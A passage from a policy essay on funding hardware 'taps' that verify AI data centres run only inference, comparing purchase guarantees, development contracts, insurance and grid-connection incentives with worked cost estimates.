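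An agreement could also divide the market. The design in the technical note on taps lets the operator watch everything a tap sends out, so only the inspecting side has to trust the tap's processors. The American and Chinese governments could then each buy from their own suppliers, which would avoid the difficult job of building a supply chain that both trust. But two orders of 5,000 devices would each have a margin of only $50 million, so each country would attract at most one team unless it paid a higher price.

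A government can buy the devices directly without a treaty or a new law. It could install them in its own supercomputers, since it already controls the buildings. Equipping 200 racks would cost $2.8 million and show whether the devices are reliable in daily use. It would not detect secret training elsewhere, because the largest AI companies mostly use private data centres.

Governments could persuade some private operators to install the devices by offering faster grid connections instead of cash. Carnegie estimates that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a data centre a year sooner. For a 100-megawatt site, opening one week earlier would be worth about as much as the devices cost. Most operators who accepted would be those who already planned to use the site only for inference, so the offer cannot replace a law or treaty. But it could give the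 manufacturer early customers and leave inspectors with fewer sites to worry about.

Insurance could create demand for audits in a similar way. Tomei and colleagues cite cyber insurance, where insurers charge lower premiums to customers with good security and refuse some with poor security. Insurance should work better for common, measurable accidents than for a secret training run, whose damage might be too large for any insurer to cover.

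### When AI changes before delivery

A vaccine specification could stay the same for ten years because the bacterium changed slowly, but AI data centres replace their equipment often. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang et al., 2025) lists frequent upgrades among the reasons these data centres cost so much. According to the technical note on taps, manufacturing taps for the copper cables inside racks would require at least a year of preparation, and by then the newest racks may use faster connections.

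Models change too. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second might let a rack handle text but prevent it from generating video. If the funder raises the limit to allow video, it also leaves more room for training. Researchers may also find training methods that need much less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* includes a guess that people would need at least a year to get around the stricter measures, but makes no such prediction for a case in which advanced AI does the research.

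One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the more basic problem that controls on giant data centres may not prevent dangerous AI if researchers publish a training method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another participant replied that the plan also tries to slow progress in algorithms. But a purchase guarantee for data-centre devices cannot cover the risk of such a method being published, because the devices would then be obsolete even if they worked perfectly.

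A specification based on results will last longer than one that names a chip or a cable. Programmable devices can also adapt to new equipment. But every update gives an attacker another opportunity, so an independent laboratory would have to approve each update.

If the specification has to change, somebody must bear the loss. A funder that can change it freely can use that power to avoid paying. Suppose teams expect a 30% chance that the funder will cancel after a device has passed the test. The expected margin falls from $100 million to $70 million, only two of the four teams enter, and the chance of success falls to 64%. A cancellation fee of $75 million for the successful team would raise the expected margin to $92.5 million and keep all four teams. If it cancelled, the funder would pay $75 million for an unneeded design instead of $140 million for unneeded devices.

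### The case for ordinary contracts

A funder could avoid much of this complexity by paying selected teams to develop the device and ordering it only if it works. The development contract can fix the production price in advance, so that a team can't demand a higher price once its device works. Because the funder has already paid for the research, this price can be close to the production cost, say $5,000 per device.

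In the example with two capable firms, a funder using contracts would spend $40 million on research and have a 64% chance of placing a $50 million order, for an average cost of $72 million. The guarantee at $14,000 would have the same chance of success but cost an average of $89.6 million. With four firms, the contracts would cost an average of $123.5 million and the guarantee $121.9 million. Competition among the four firms leaves them little excess profit, so the funder no longer overpays by using the guarantee.

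Contracts also let the funder redirect a team when a new chip appears, without arguing about whether the old specification still applies. The funder can require ownership of the design and ask another company to manufacture it. But the funder loses the research money if both teams fail, which happens 36% of the time in the example. It must also choose the teams and monitor their progress, and a team with a guaranteed income has less reason to abandon a bad idea.

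The arithmetic assumes that a paid team works as hard and spends as carefully as one that risks its own money. If contracts raised each team's research costs from $20 million to $30 million, two teams would cost an average of $92 million, and the advantage would disappear. This is a realistic concern because defence projects often cost more than planned.

For inference-only devices, contracts still look like the better way to start. Few teams have the necessary access, nobody has shown that a complete system works, and the specification will probably change as engineers learn from the first pilots. A funder could pay two or three teams to build prototypes and let testers attack them in a public data centre. If one design survives, the remaining task is to build a factory, even though there may be no customers until there is a treaty. A guaranteed order for the first 10,000 devices would then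 address that risk, which the manufacturer cannot reduce through better engineering.
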